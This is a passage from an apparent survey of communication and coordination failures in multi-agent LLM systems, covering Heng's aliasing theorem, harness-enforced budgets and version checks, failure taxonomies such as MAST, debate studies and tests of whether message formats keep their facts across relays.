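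Asking questions clearly improved the booking results, but the evidence for a schema is weaker there. Sonnet's lead of 72% over 67% comes from about three bookings in a single run. Its score on bookings where the airline was unambiguous rose from 23% with guessing to 66% with the schema, so some of the benefit probably came from going through the fields one at a time. The test also favored every method that asked questions, because a program with access to the right interpretation answered them. A real agent might not know the answer, or might misunderstand the question.

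### What it costs to ask

Every question adds messages and usually more model calls. On ambiguous bookings, the models that decided for themselves whether to ask needed about three calls each, while guessing needed one. Asking is worthwhile when:

```
chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake  >  cost of asking
```

A prose exchange cost $0.02 in Agora's demonstration. At that price, when a ticket to the wrong city would waste $200, asking first saves money on average once the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 1 in 10,000. The threshold is much higher if a customer has to answer and the fare may rise in the meantime. A protocol could therefore require confirmation for purchases and other steps that are hard to undo, and leave the rest to the agents' judgement.

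Maintaining vocabularies takes more work in some fields than in others. Airlines already share a list of airport codes, so a travel context can refer to it. Companies have no such list for "high-risk cases" or "urgent". They would have to negotiate definitions, publish new versions and keep old agents working, as A2A's developers did when they changed its message format. Poslad also warns that using one elaborate ontology for the whole message makes messages harder to parse and can slow down systems that handle many of them.

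Even with a good vocabulary, agents can miss an ambiguity. Fleming and colleagues note that an agent might misread "next Tuesday", yet in their example of layer 9, the software turns the phrase into 4 November and asks only about New York. A customer who said it on Monday 3 November might well have meant the 11th, but the schema check would pass 4 November because it is a valid date. This is an argument for requiring confirmation even when neither agent has a question. If the booking agent has to state the date before it buys the ticket, the assistant or the customer can still notice that it is a week too early.

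## The case for keeping shared facts outside the agents

Clarifying questions and confirmations help only if somebody in the conversation knows the answer. Suppose a customer's email gives a deadline of 03/04/2027 and the customer can't be reached. The order agent and the warehouse agent can exchange well-formed messages without ever learning which number is the month. Agents that each see only their own spending may also be unable to tell whether together they have exceeded a shared limit.

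No message format would have helped in either case, although the agents may seem to have misunderstood each other. Some researchers therefore want ordinary software, such as a database or the harness, to hold the agents' shared facts and enforce their common limits. Developers do run into such problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of the Agno framework reporting that "team shared context is lost whenever moving on to subsequent agent".

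*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) develops this view into a theory and tests it in ten studies. The theory covers failures in which no agent can see the deciding fact, and failures in which the agents hold pieces of information that each look right but can't all be true of the same situation. Heng works at Tote AI, which sells checkout systems for shops with fuel pumps (VCBacked, *Tote.ai*, 2025).

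### When two situations look the same

Heng calls each possible state of affairs a world and uses four symbols:

```
x      a possible world
C(x)   the actions that are valid in x
Ω(x)   everything the decision maker observes in x
π(y)   the action that policy π chooses after observing y
```

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. Heng's Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem gives the condition under which some policy is always right. For every observation, all the worlds that could have produced it must share at least one valid action:

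```
some π has π(Ω(x)) ∈ C(x) for every x
        if and only if
for every observation y, the sets C(x) of all worlds x
with Ω(x) = y have an action in common
```

To prove this, suppose such a policy exists. It chooses the same action, π(y), in every world that produces the observation y. Since the policy is always right, π(y) is valid in all of those worlds. Conversely, suppose the worlds that produce each observation share a valid action. A policy that chooses a shared valid action for each observation is then right in every world.

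The customer's email could mean a deadline of 4 March or 3 April. If the customer doesn't mind early delivery, delivering by 4 March is valid under both readings, and the agents don't need to know which month the customer meant. But if the customer wants the parcel on the day itself, no delivery date is valid under both readings, so every policy fails under one of them unless an agent can wait and ask the customer. Asking is valid under both readings but adds a delay.

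### What a guess can achieve

An agent could also choose at random. Suppose k worlds look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent has the same information in all k worlds, so it draws its action from the same probability distribution P each time. Its chance of success in world i is the probability that P gives to the actions valid there. Because these sets of actions don't overlap, the chances can't add up to more than 1:

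```
p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_k  =  P(C(x₁)) + P(C(x₂)) + ... + P(C(x_k))  ≤  1
```

If an agent can't tell which of k worlds it is in, and no action is valid in more than one of them, its chances of success in the k worlds add up to at most 1. At least one of those chances is no greater than 1/k, so with ten such worlds, no method of guessing can guarantee more than a 10% chance of success in all of them. The agent can guarantee exactly 1/k by taking one valid action from each world and choosing among them with equal probability. A hint that narrows ten worlds to two raises the guarantee to one half, and only a hint that identifies the world can raise it further. Random choice does better when valid actions overlap. For example, if a and b are valid in one world, b and c in a second, and a and c in a third, choosing among the three actions with equal probability succeeds two times in three in every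 world.

The bound applies to the worst case. A shop whose customers nearly all live in Europe can read 03/04 as 3 April and will usually be right, because that meaning is more common among them than 4 March.

### Why discussion doesn't supply a missing fact

Each agent computes its first message from what it has observed. It computes later messages from those observations and the messages it has received, which ultimately come from other agents' observations. Every message and the final decision therefore depend only on what the agents collectively observed at the start. If two possible worlds give every agent the same observations, the conversation runs the same way in both, so the agents can't use it to tell which world is real. Random variation in the models' output doesn't change this, because it is unrelated to which world is real. A tool call can help because it brings in a new observation.

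Information theory has an older and more general version of this result, the data processing inequality. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to agents. If Y is the right answer, C is the full context and M is a message computed from C, then:

```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so a message can't reveal more about the answer than the context it came from. This limit implies that a single agent with the whole context always does at least as well as a team, but only if, as *PACE* (2026) points out, the two have equal budgets of reasoning tokens and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows.

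Heng's first study tested how a missing fact affected GPT-6 Sol. In each of 40 tasks, the model received a log of 60 events in which three teams changed a shared parameter, undid changes or restored them. It had to name the current version. Each task had two forms, one with the full log and one with the last event missing from the log, which left three possible answers and a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

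| What the model had | Correct, event visible | Correct, event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that couldn't reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that could read the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| A sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

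None of the scores from 12 to 17 is significantly better than chance. In a follow-up on 80 new tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both got all 80 right with the fact. Without it, Opus got 13 to 21 right and Haiku at most 6. Haiku scored below chance because it usually answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing.

The theorem implies that no model could reliably solve the hidden version, so these results mostly confirm that Heng built the tasks correctly. The models' confidence is more informative. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden. A harness that let the model stop and ask could have used that drop, but the task required an answer.

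The theorem also doesn't cover teams that fail even though their members together have all the facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If they exchange the connector types, they can tell whether the order was right. If each sends only its estimate of the chance of a match, both send 50% and neither learns anything. On 60 cases that also involved capacity and temperature, combining such estimates gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications gave 60.

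In another test, one agent held a table and a second knew which entry mattered. Under a tight limit on message length, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent began by naming the entry, but only 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the question. Writing the table more compactly removed the difference for tables of up to 64 entries. In these cases the errors did come from what the agents told each other, and a better message fixed them.

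### The beam that grows by 16 millimetres

Heng's second kind of failure can occur even when the agents hold all the information they need. Three agents work on one steel beam. Design records its length in metres and passes it on in millimetres, Fabrication converts that to inches, and Cost converts the inches back to metres. An inch is 25.4 millimetres, but Fabrication divides by 25:

```
                         with the error        correct
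Design                   1 m                   1 m
Design to Fabrication    × 1000    1000 mm     × 1000    1000 mm
Fabrication to Cost      ÷ 25      40 in       ÷ 25.4    39.37 in
Cost to Design           × 0.0254  1.016 m     × 0.0254  1 m
```

Forty inches is a plausible length for a beam of about a metre. Fabrication's conversion also passes a round-trip check, since 40 times 25 is 1,000 again. Someone can find the error by following the length around the whole loop and comparing 1.016 with 1. A programmer could also look up the right factor for inches and test the faulty step alone. But many translations between agents, such as those between two companies' product categories, have no published factor to compare with.

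Heng shows that a network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when translating a value around any loop returns the original value. Software can check this without following every loop. It can choose links that connect all the agents without forming a loop, carry a value along them, and test each remaining link once. A connected network of V agents and E links needs E − V + 1 tests. The three beam agents need one test, and ten agents with a link between every pair need 36.

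A closed loop shows that the translations agree with each other, but not that they are right. If Cost also converted at 25 millimetres to the inch, it would turn 40 inches back into 1 metre, and the check would pass even though Fabrication cut the beam to 40 true inches, or 1.016 metres.

### When checking each pair is enough

Loops cause trouble for plans and constraints as well as for units. Suppose one agent schedules packing, another inspection and a third collection, and each job can happen on Monday or Tuesday. The first two agents agree to use the same day, and so do the last two. The contract requires packing and collection to fall on different days. Any two of these rules can hold together, but all three can't, so checking each pair of agents separately doesn't reveal the conflict.

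Checks between pairs are enough if the connections between the agents' shared information form a tree, which has no loops, as database researchers worked out in the early 1980s. A planner, a coder and a tester form a tree if each hands work to the next. So does a team in which every agent deals only with an orchestrator that holds all the shared fields. If there is a loop, some sets of rules will pass every check between pairs and still contradict each other. Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed group size, some contradictions appear only in a bigger group. The agents can avoid this particular problem by comparing the days they have chosen instead of the days that remain possible.

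Heng looked for such contradictions in vocabularies for describing academic conferences. Matching programs link terms that mean the same thing in two vocabularies. A chain of these links can start at one term in a vocabulary and end at a different term in the same vocabulary. In one real case, chains of links merged "Author" with "Author_of_paper", a narrower term in the same vocabulary. Of 45 sets of links that matching systems produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained a collision that checking the vocabularies two at a time could not find.

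In a further study, Heng built 40 tasks from these real conflicts and had GPT-6 Sol choose which links to keep. An agent that saw all the vocabularies left no collisions. When separate agents each handled one pair and the harness merged their choices, hidden collisions remained in 9 of the 40 merges. Checking each pair separately found none of them, while checking the whole network found all nine. The harness then reported each conflict to every agent involved, and each dropped its own link, so the agents removed 47 links to fix nine collisions. The average matching accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

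Giving one agent the full view would have avoided the problem here, but that isn't always possible. As *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) notes, a code repository can be too large for one context, and one agent may be unable to read another's sensor data.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, found that agents' probability estimates can be sensible individually but inconsistent when combined. For example, one agent might give an outcome a 60% chance while another gives a 60% chance to an outcome that excludes it. Across 1,876 groups of related claims, between 33% and 94% of the combined estimates broke the rules of probability. Asking another model to combine the estimates didn't solve the problem, but a fixed calculation did.

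### A limit that nobody owns

If two agents share a limit of 10 tool calls and have used none, each can correctly judge that it may make 6. If both do, they make 12 in total. Checking each agent's own count can't prevent this, because neither count includes the other agent's calls.

Heng tested such a limit on Kim, Kim and colleagues' *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses operating-system permissions to separate three roles. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor edits the files and runs commands, and a Verifier judges the result. In one task, the whole team could run commands at most 20 times. Heng ran each arrangement five times with GPT-6 Sol in every role.

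Ordinary teams exceeded the 20-command limit in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but they still exceeded the limit in four of the five runs. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Average progress on the task was about the same with enforcement (0.874) as without it (0.860). Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier also prevented every violation. Quotas need no running total for the team, but one agent can't use another's unused commands.

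Enforcement produced zero overruns by design, because the harness refuses the 21st command. The useful finding is that seeing the number wasn't enough to keep agents within the limit. Better models may not solve this by themselves, since *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how well agents perform and how well they judge their remaining budget.

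The component that keeps a shared limit can be very simple. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, some because several agents checked the balance before any had recorded its spending. In a test that reproduced this race, a counter without a proper lock went over budget in all 30 runs, while one with a proper lock never did, because the lock lets only one agent check and update the counter at a time.

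Limits on tokens or money are harder to enforce exactly than limits on commands, because the harness can measure what a model call uses only after the call has finished, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains. Khan's program therefore reserves an estimated amount before each call and blocks the call if the estimate exceeds the balance. With its default settings, it reserves four to six times what the call actually uses, so it may block calls that would have fit within the balance.

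### Facts that change after an agent reads them

A harness normally appends new text to an agent's context and leaves the older text unchanged. If an agent reads a price of $30 and the shop then raises it to $45, the agent keeps using $30 until something prompts it to look again. *CoAgent* (2026) describes this gap between the agent's view and the current state. The same thing happens in shared code when one agent renames a function that another has already read.

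The usual remedy is a version number. The agent's order records that it relied on version 3 of the price. Before placing the order, the harness checks that version 3 is still current and rejects the order if the shop has published version 4. The check and the purchase have to happen in a single step, or the price could change between them. The harness also needs a record of everything that influenced the order, including a quote that the agent read several turns earlier.

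Heng tested this in simulated telephone support, changing facts while the agent worked. The agent acted on an outdated figure in all 10 runs with ordinary checks on the current state, but never with version checks. In another 15 runs, something silently undid a change the agent had made. The harness detected this and sent the agent one notice, and the agent made the change again every time. Heng caused these failures deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

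*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) reports that current orchestrators don't track what each agent reads and writes. *S-Bus* (2026) adds that three common frameworks, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, have no rules for which agent owns shared data.

In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a drawback of using database methods for agents. A database finishes most transactions almost at once, but an agent may think for minutes. If it locks a record for that long, the other agents have to wait. If it works without a lock and the version check then fails, it has wasted all that computation. They still argue that developers should treat many apparent communication failures as problems of simultaneous access.

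### How much is new, and how strong the evidence is

Heng acknowledges that much of the theory is old. Researchers in distributed computing have long argued that a process can't react to a difference it can't observe, and since at least 1991 reinforcement learning researchers have studied situations that look alike to a learner. The rule about trees comes from database theory, the rule about loops from work on aligning coordinate frames, and version checks and quotas from database papers of the 1980s. The contributions Heng claims as new are the form of the theorem that deals with valid actions, the exact limits for guesses and hints, and a proof that finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is computationally hard. The main theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so its practical use is in checking, after a team fails, whether any agent had access to the fact that decided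 the matter.

The experiments are small. The budget result rests on five runs of one task for each arrangement, and that study and the one on split vocabularies each used a single model. There were four violations when the count was shown and none when it was enforced, a difference with a one-sided p-value of 0.024. The 9 collisions in 40 merges are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 38%. The follow-up on Claude models is also Heng's own work. These samples show that the failures can happen to a current model, but not what share of the problems in working systems those failures explain.

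### Who writes the rules

A harness can enforce only the rules someone gives it, and those rules are easy to get wrong. In Heng's first attempt at the budget study, the guard made no difference over 27 runs because it counted entries in an internal ledger while the teams overspent on shell commands. The task generator had also set limits between 15 and 30, while the grading program always used 20. Heng found the mismatch only in an audit after the scores were in.

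Rules also change. In a simulation of 200 projects with a purchasing budget, Heng added new approval requirements partway through. A harness that kept its old rules accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. One that adopted the new rules but still read only the old fields blocked 2,618 of 11,161 valid purchases, because those fields didn't show whether the purchases had the new approvals. A procedure that searched for the missing fields after each change made neither mistake, and used 28% of the resources needed to show the harness every field. But the simulation gave the procedure each new rule in a form that software could use. In a company, the rule might arrive as a paragraph in an email, and a person or a model would have to translate it, with the same risk of error as when COVENANT turns prose into a graph.

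Ownership is harder to settle between companies. A shop and a warehouse may each keep a record of the same order and have no reason to accept the other's as final. They can name one record as authoritative in a contract, or divide the shared limit into quotas. However, Heng's studies don't test teams whose members answer to different organisations.

### When software can't decide what is valid

The theory assumes that each world has a definite set of valid actions and that the harness can compute which are safe. These assumptions hold for 20 commands or a version number, but not for an instruction such as "flag high-risk cases" unless somebody first decides what counts as high risk.

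Such a judgement has to come from a person or a model, but a harness can still require a named person's approval before a payment, store the decision and stop agents from acting on an older one. Relying on a model's judgement is risky. In TeamBench, Kim and colleagues found that when Verifiers gave a verdict on work that had failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time.

A shared record can also be as ambiguous as a message. If the database has one field, `deadline: 2027-04-03`, the order agent and the warehouse agent will always read the same date but may disagree about whether it means dispatch or arrival. Checks on the version, the loop or the budget will not detect this disagreement.

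## How much failure comes from communication

Better message formats, clarifying questions and shared records can prevent only failures that depend on what agents tell each other. An agent that can't do arithmetic will get a total wrong however clearly another agent states the task. The value of better communication therefore depends on how often poor communication causes failures, and the record of a failed run rarely shows whether it did. If a warehouse agent ships a parcel late, the order agent may have left out the transit time, or the warehouse agent may have known the transit time and subtracted it incorrectly.

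Few researchers have directly studied how much failure comes from communication. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail, and only two were mainly about coordination between agents.

### MAST: fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the first large count of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 traces, which are full records of agents' messages and actions, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. They read 150 traces closely and drew up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. A language model then applied these labels at scale, sometimes giving one trace several labels.

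Annotators sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human annotators reached 0.88 with each other, and the model reached 0.77 with them.

In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, system design problems account for 44.2% of the labels, inter-agent misalignment for 32.3% and poor verification for 23.5%. Other writers quote different shares, partly because the paper also includes charts of smaller samples. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports several percentages for its own agents that are identical to MAST's. They appear to be reprinted from MAST, so they don't confirm its figures.

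Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in how agents interact while they carry out a task. It has six subtypes:

| Subtype | What happens | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| No request for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
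| Conversation reset | An agent restarts the conversation and loses progress | 2.2% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another needs | 0.85% |

In one trace, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an account with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the login needed a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed.

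Only three of the subtypes (missing clarification, ignored input and withholding) are clearly about what one agent told or asked another, and together they make up about 10% of all labels. The largest subtype, reasoning-action mismatch, can happen to an agent working alone. But some communication failures may be in the other two groups, since an agent that disobeys its instructions may have misread them.

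The share of each type of failure also depends on how the team works. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that could consult a stronger model. The two dominant errors were incorrect verification and ignored input, which is rare in the original MAST data. Ignored input was particularly common on programming tasks when something other than the agent decided when to consult the stronger model.

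A label also doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues found the same labels in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found needless repetition in 59% to 71% of Gemini-3-Flash traces, whether or not the run succeeded.

### What the other agent knows

Some of these failures happen because one agent misjudges what another knows or needs. Psychologists call the ability to make such judgements theory of mind. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) re-examines the MAST traces labelled as misalignment to see how many of the failures came from this kind of misjudgement.

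Ishfaq and Melo's first inventory had 423 such traces. In 258 of them, the model was working on mathematics problems and its only partner was a program that ran its code. Such a program has no beliefs or intentions to misjudge, so they excluded all 258 after checking eight.

They then examined 242 traces from other systems, including extra runs from MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company. A trace qualified only if the acting agent failed to take into account another agent's identifiable role, belief or knowledge, the record showed what the acting agent should have done instead, and the trace yielded a clear question with a clear answer. Only 39 traces (16%) qualified.

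In one case, an agent working with Spotify needed an access token, but the supervisor agent kept offering account passwords. In another, a coding agent scheduling a daily job wrote the time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23, and the testing agent checked the job's behaviour without first checking the field.

Typed fields could have caught two of these three mistakes. A login field that accepts only phone numbers would reject an email address, and a validator would reject a time in the hour field. But the phone agent would still have had to tell the supervisor why the login failed. The Spotify mistake is harder to catch this way because a password and a token are both strings.

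The results for MetaGPT differ sharply between models:

| Model | Misalignment traces examined | Clear failures to track another agent's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 28 |
| Claude | 47 | 4 |
| Qwen | 31 | 4 |
| CodeLlama | 86 | 0 |

Many of CodeLlama's traces contained little more than echoed prompts and loops of questions and answers. Cemri and colleagues also found far fewer misalignment labels with Qwen than with CodeLlama in the same frameworks. Misalignment in a model as weak as CodeLlama is largely a symptom of its general limitations. But GPT-4o, a much stronger model, produced most of the clear cases, so greater ability alone doesn't remove the problem. The tasks and kinds of failure differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank their theory of mind.

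The 16% isn't an estimate of all miscommunication either, because the conditions exclude any case with a second plausible explanation. In a reliability test, two annotators agreed on 17 of 18 traces. Agreement by chance would have been about 31%, so kappa is 0.92, but 18 traces is a small sample. Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the 39 cases, but the training barely changed the model's weights, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on such cases helps.

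### Errors that nobody corrects

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasons and can revise its own. Most debates on non-programming questions ran for up to five rounds, and if the agents still disagreed, a moderator or supervisor chose the answer.

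The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in fields including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The teams got 3,543 wrong, and 3,211 of those debates had lasted more than one round. A language model labelled these failures, again with several labels allowed for each:

| Kind of failure | What happens | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group doesn't repair an error or loses a correction | 94.9% |
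| Consensus | The group agrees too early or keeps changing its answer | 83.4% |
| Coordination | The moderator, roles or procedure make things worse | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents don't find evidence or don't use it properly | 44.5% |
| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the question or reasons badly | 43.3% |
| Communication | Agents don't share, interpret or challenge reasoning well | 14.2% |

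In the paper's title, "communication" has a broad sense that covers all six rows. Communication failures in the narrower sense were rare. Agents worked from different interpretations of the question in 98 debates, about 3%, and failed to share relevant information in 29, about 1%. Mismatched interpretations were also among the easier errors for the group to correct.

The 94.9% figure is not very surprising, because a group whose debate contains an error and ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and the average was 2.4 errors per debate.

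| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made as many mistakes in reasoning and evidence as failed ones, but they were much better at abandoning them. Developers may therefore reduce wrong answers more by helping agents correct their mistakes than by trying to prevent every one.

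When most agents began with the wrong answer, the group reached the right one only about a third of the time. Groups ended up wrong in about 9% of cases where most agents began with the right answer. Discussion corrected more answers than it made wrong, except on ethics questions. However, the group overrode an initially correct minority and ended up wrong in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven.

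Stated confidence was a poor guide to who was right. It rose by about 10 points during debates that ended in a wrong answer and by about 6 points during those that ended in a correct one. Heng saw GPT-6 Sol's confidence fall when a deciding fact was missing, but that was a different model, and it answered without this kind of debate.

The comparison between successful and failed debates has a weakness, because the model that labelled the failures was told that they had failed, while the model that labelled the successes wasn't told the outcome. A model told that the answer was wrong may be more likely to call an early agreement premature. Errors in the narrow communication category were more common in successful debates, at 34.6% against 18.4%. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to the difference in instructions and interpret only the large gaps.

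### What lowered the failure rate

Pitre and colleagues looked for causes by comparing teams that answered the same questions but differed in one feature. The largest effect came from retrieval, which gave the agents access to relevant documents. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. This comparison uses only right and wrong answers, so it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. The result also fits Heng's argument that discussion can't supply a fact that nobody in the group has.

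Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and explicit roles such as "skeptic" or "verifier" had no detectable effect on the overall failure rate. Adding a supervisor made groups switch answers less often but didn't improve their accuracy.

Access to evidence probably explains most of the apparent benefit of roles on HotpotQA. Three agents without documents got 39% right, and a team with roles got 71%, but one of those roles, the evidence reader, had access to the supporting text. A team with tools got 74%.

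These results weaken the case for adding agents, but they don't show whether better message formats would help, because none of the comparisons changed the format. Debates also differ from delegated work because every debater receives the original question and doesn't rely on another agent's brief. In delegated work, a spending limit can get lost in a handoff, and two coding agents can assume different interfaces, so misunderstandings may well cause more than 3% of failures.

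The automatic labels seem reasonably reliable. On 200 failed debates with human labels, they scored 0.91 out of 1 for the six broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones, on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. The age and size of the models are a bigger concern. The debaters ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, far behind the strongest models of late 2026, and many of the MAST traces come from even older models. Newer, more capable models might correct each other more readily, or they might be more persuasive when they are wrong.

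### The same model alone and in a team

A more direct way to separate communication from ability is to give one model a whole problem and then divide the same problem among several copies of it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, did this with 30 kinds of computing task. In the simplest, each agent holds part of a list of numbers, and the team must find the largest number in the whole list. The researchers measured the cost of dividing the work as:

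```
loss = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)
```

With GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two agents lost 15–49% of the single agent's success rate. Teams of 50 lost 80–100% on the two harder groups of tasks. The single agent used the same model, so inability to solve the underlying problem can't explain the loss.

The choice of model affected success more than how the agents communicated. Across all the team experiments, the average success rate was 8.2% for Qwen3, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, although some of this spread must reflect how well each model solves the tasks alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40% of the time when each message went to every agent and 32% when the agents shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did best, at 20%, when agents sent messages to particular agents, and succeeded 14% of the time when every agent received everything.

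Liu and colleagues conclude that agents share enough information but fail to combine it. On the simplest group of tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88.0% but a success rate of 62.0%. The partial score for these tasks is the share of agents whose answers were right or nearly right, while success requires every agent to be right. But an agent could also get the answer wrong because it never received one of the numbers, so the gap between the scores could come from the messages or from the reasoning that followed.

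Some failures begin before the agents exchange anything. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests whether an orchestrator gives each agent the right information in its initial prompt. To do this, the orchestrator must work out what each agent knows and needs. An agent that fails because of a faulty prompt may later be mistaken for a weak agent.

### From labels to causes

People find it hard to locate the cause of a failure even with the full record. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently identified the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

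Researchers can get better evidence by changing part of a failed run and seeing whether the result improves. Running the task again isn't enough, because the agents may make different choices from the start and succeed by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built software that replays the recorded results up to a chosen step, makes one change there, and then lets the agents continue.

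The researchers applied the method to 536 failed attempts at web tasks by teams from three frameworks. One change at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of the failures, while the best method that restarted from the beginning repaired 6.90%, even with three attempts. The suspicious steps evidently mattered in some runs, but about four in five failures remained. The researchers sorted the failures into four categories based on the most common patterns in MAST. These were violating a constraint, repeating work, ignoring an unresolved technical problem, and acting inconsistently with a plan, all of which a single agent can also do.

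None of these studies shows that misread messages are the leading cause of failure. They do show that clear misunderstandings occur, and that dividing work creates failures which the same model avoids alone. To measure the part due to messages, someone could replay failed runs and correct only the message, then repeat the test with a stronger receiver. For the late parcel, the results might look like this:

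| | Message without transit time | Message with transit time |
|---|---|---|
| Original warehouse agent | late | on time |
| Stronger warehouse agent | on time | on time |

The stronger agent detects that the transit time is missing and looks it up. Communication and capability are both causes here, since changing either one prevents the failure. The shop could add a required `transit_days` field or pay for a better model. The field is cheaper and works with any receiver that reads it correctly, but it covers only this omission. The stronger agent might also detect other missing details that nobody thought to put in the schema.

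## Whether structured messages keep their meaning

A required `transit_days` field helps the warehouse agent only if it holds the right number. The agent that fills it in has to find that number in an email or a carrier's timetable, and every agent that rewrites the message on its way to the warehouse has to keep the number unchanged. Researchers have tested both steps by giving agents information with a known correct reading and checking how much of it the final output preserves.

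### Copying a brief six times

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested relays of six agents. The first agent read a prose brief about a software migration, an incident or a shipment and wrote it out again in full. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's version and did the same with that. The brief contained twelve facts, such as the task's owner, the budget and the step nobody was allowed to reverse.

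Zeng compared five formats, which might express one of the facts like this:

```
free prose         Ana is looking after this ticket.
careful prose      The ticket owner is Ana.
JSON               {"people": {"ticket_owner": "Ana"}, ...}
triples            ticket | owner | Ana
key-value lines    ticket_owner: Ana
```

Agents writing careful prose had instructions to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. Every JSON message had the same six top-level keys, while agents writing key-value lines could choose their own key names. At each step, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the current message, and ordinary code compared its answers with the original facts.

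When the agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, the sixth message still gave at least 97.3% of the right answers in every format. Careful prose scored 100% and JSON 99.8%. Careful prose was also 26% shorter than JSON, and it used 63% fewer tokens when Zeng counted the model's hidden reasoning.

Key-value lines had the lowest score, 97.3%. If the agents had lost 2.7% of the remaining facts each time they copied the message, the sixth message would have kept far fewer:

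```
0.973 × 0.973 × 0.973 × 0.973 × 0.973 × 0.973 = 0.849
```

The score was already about 97.3% after the first message and stayed there. The agents lost those facts when they converted the prose brief into key-value lines, and they lost almost none when they copied the lines afterwards. Only agents writing free prose kept losing facts in later messages, and their score fell by just 0.4 percentage points. When each agent also had to explain which item was most urgent, messages grew by 24–53%, but accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

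The format mattered much more with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home computer:

| Format | Correct after first message | Correct after sixth message | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 96.2% | 81.7% | 14.5 |
| JSON | 80.0% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| Key-value lines | 76.5% | 62.3% | 14.2 |
| Triples | 81.9% | 61.2% | 20.7 |

Free prose lost the most between the first and sixth messages, 21.8 points. The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it converted the brief to JSON, but it copied JSON reliably after that. Of the facts that were right in the first JSON message, 94% were still right in the sixth, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats.

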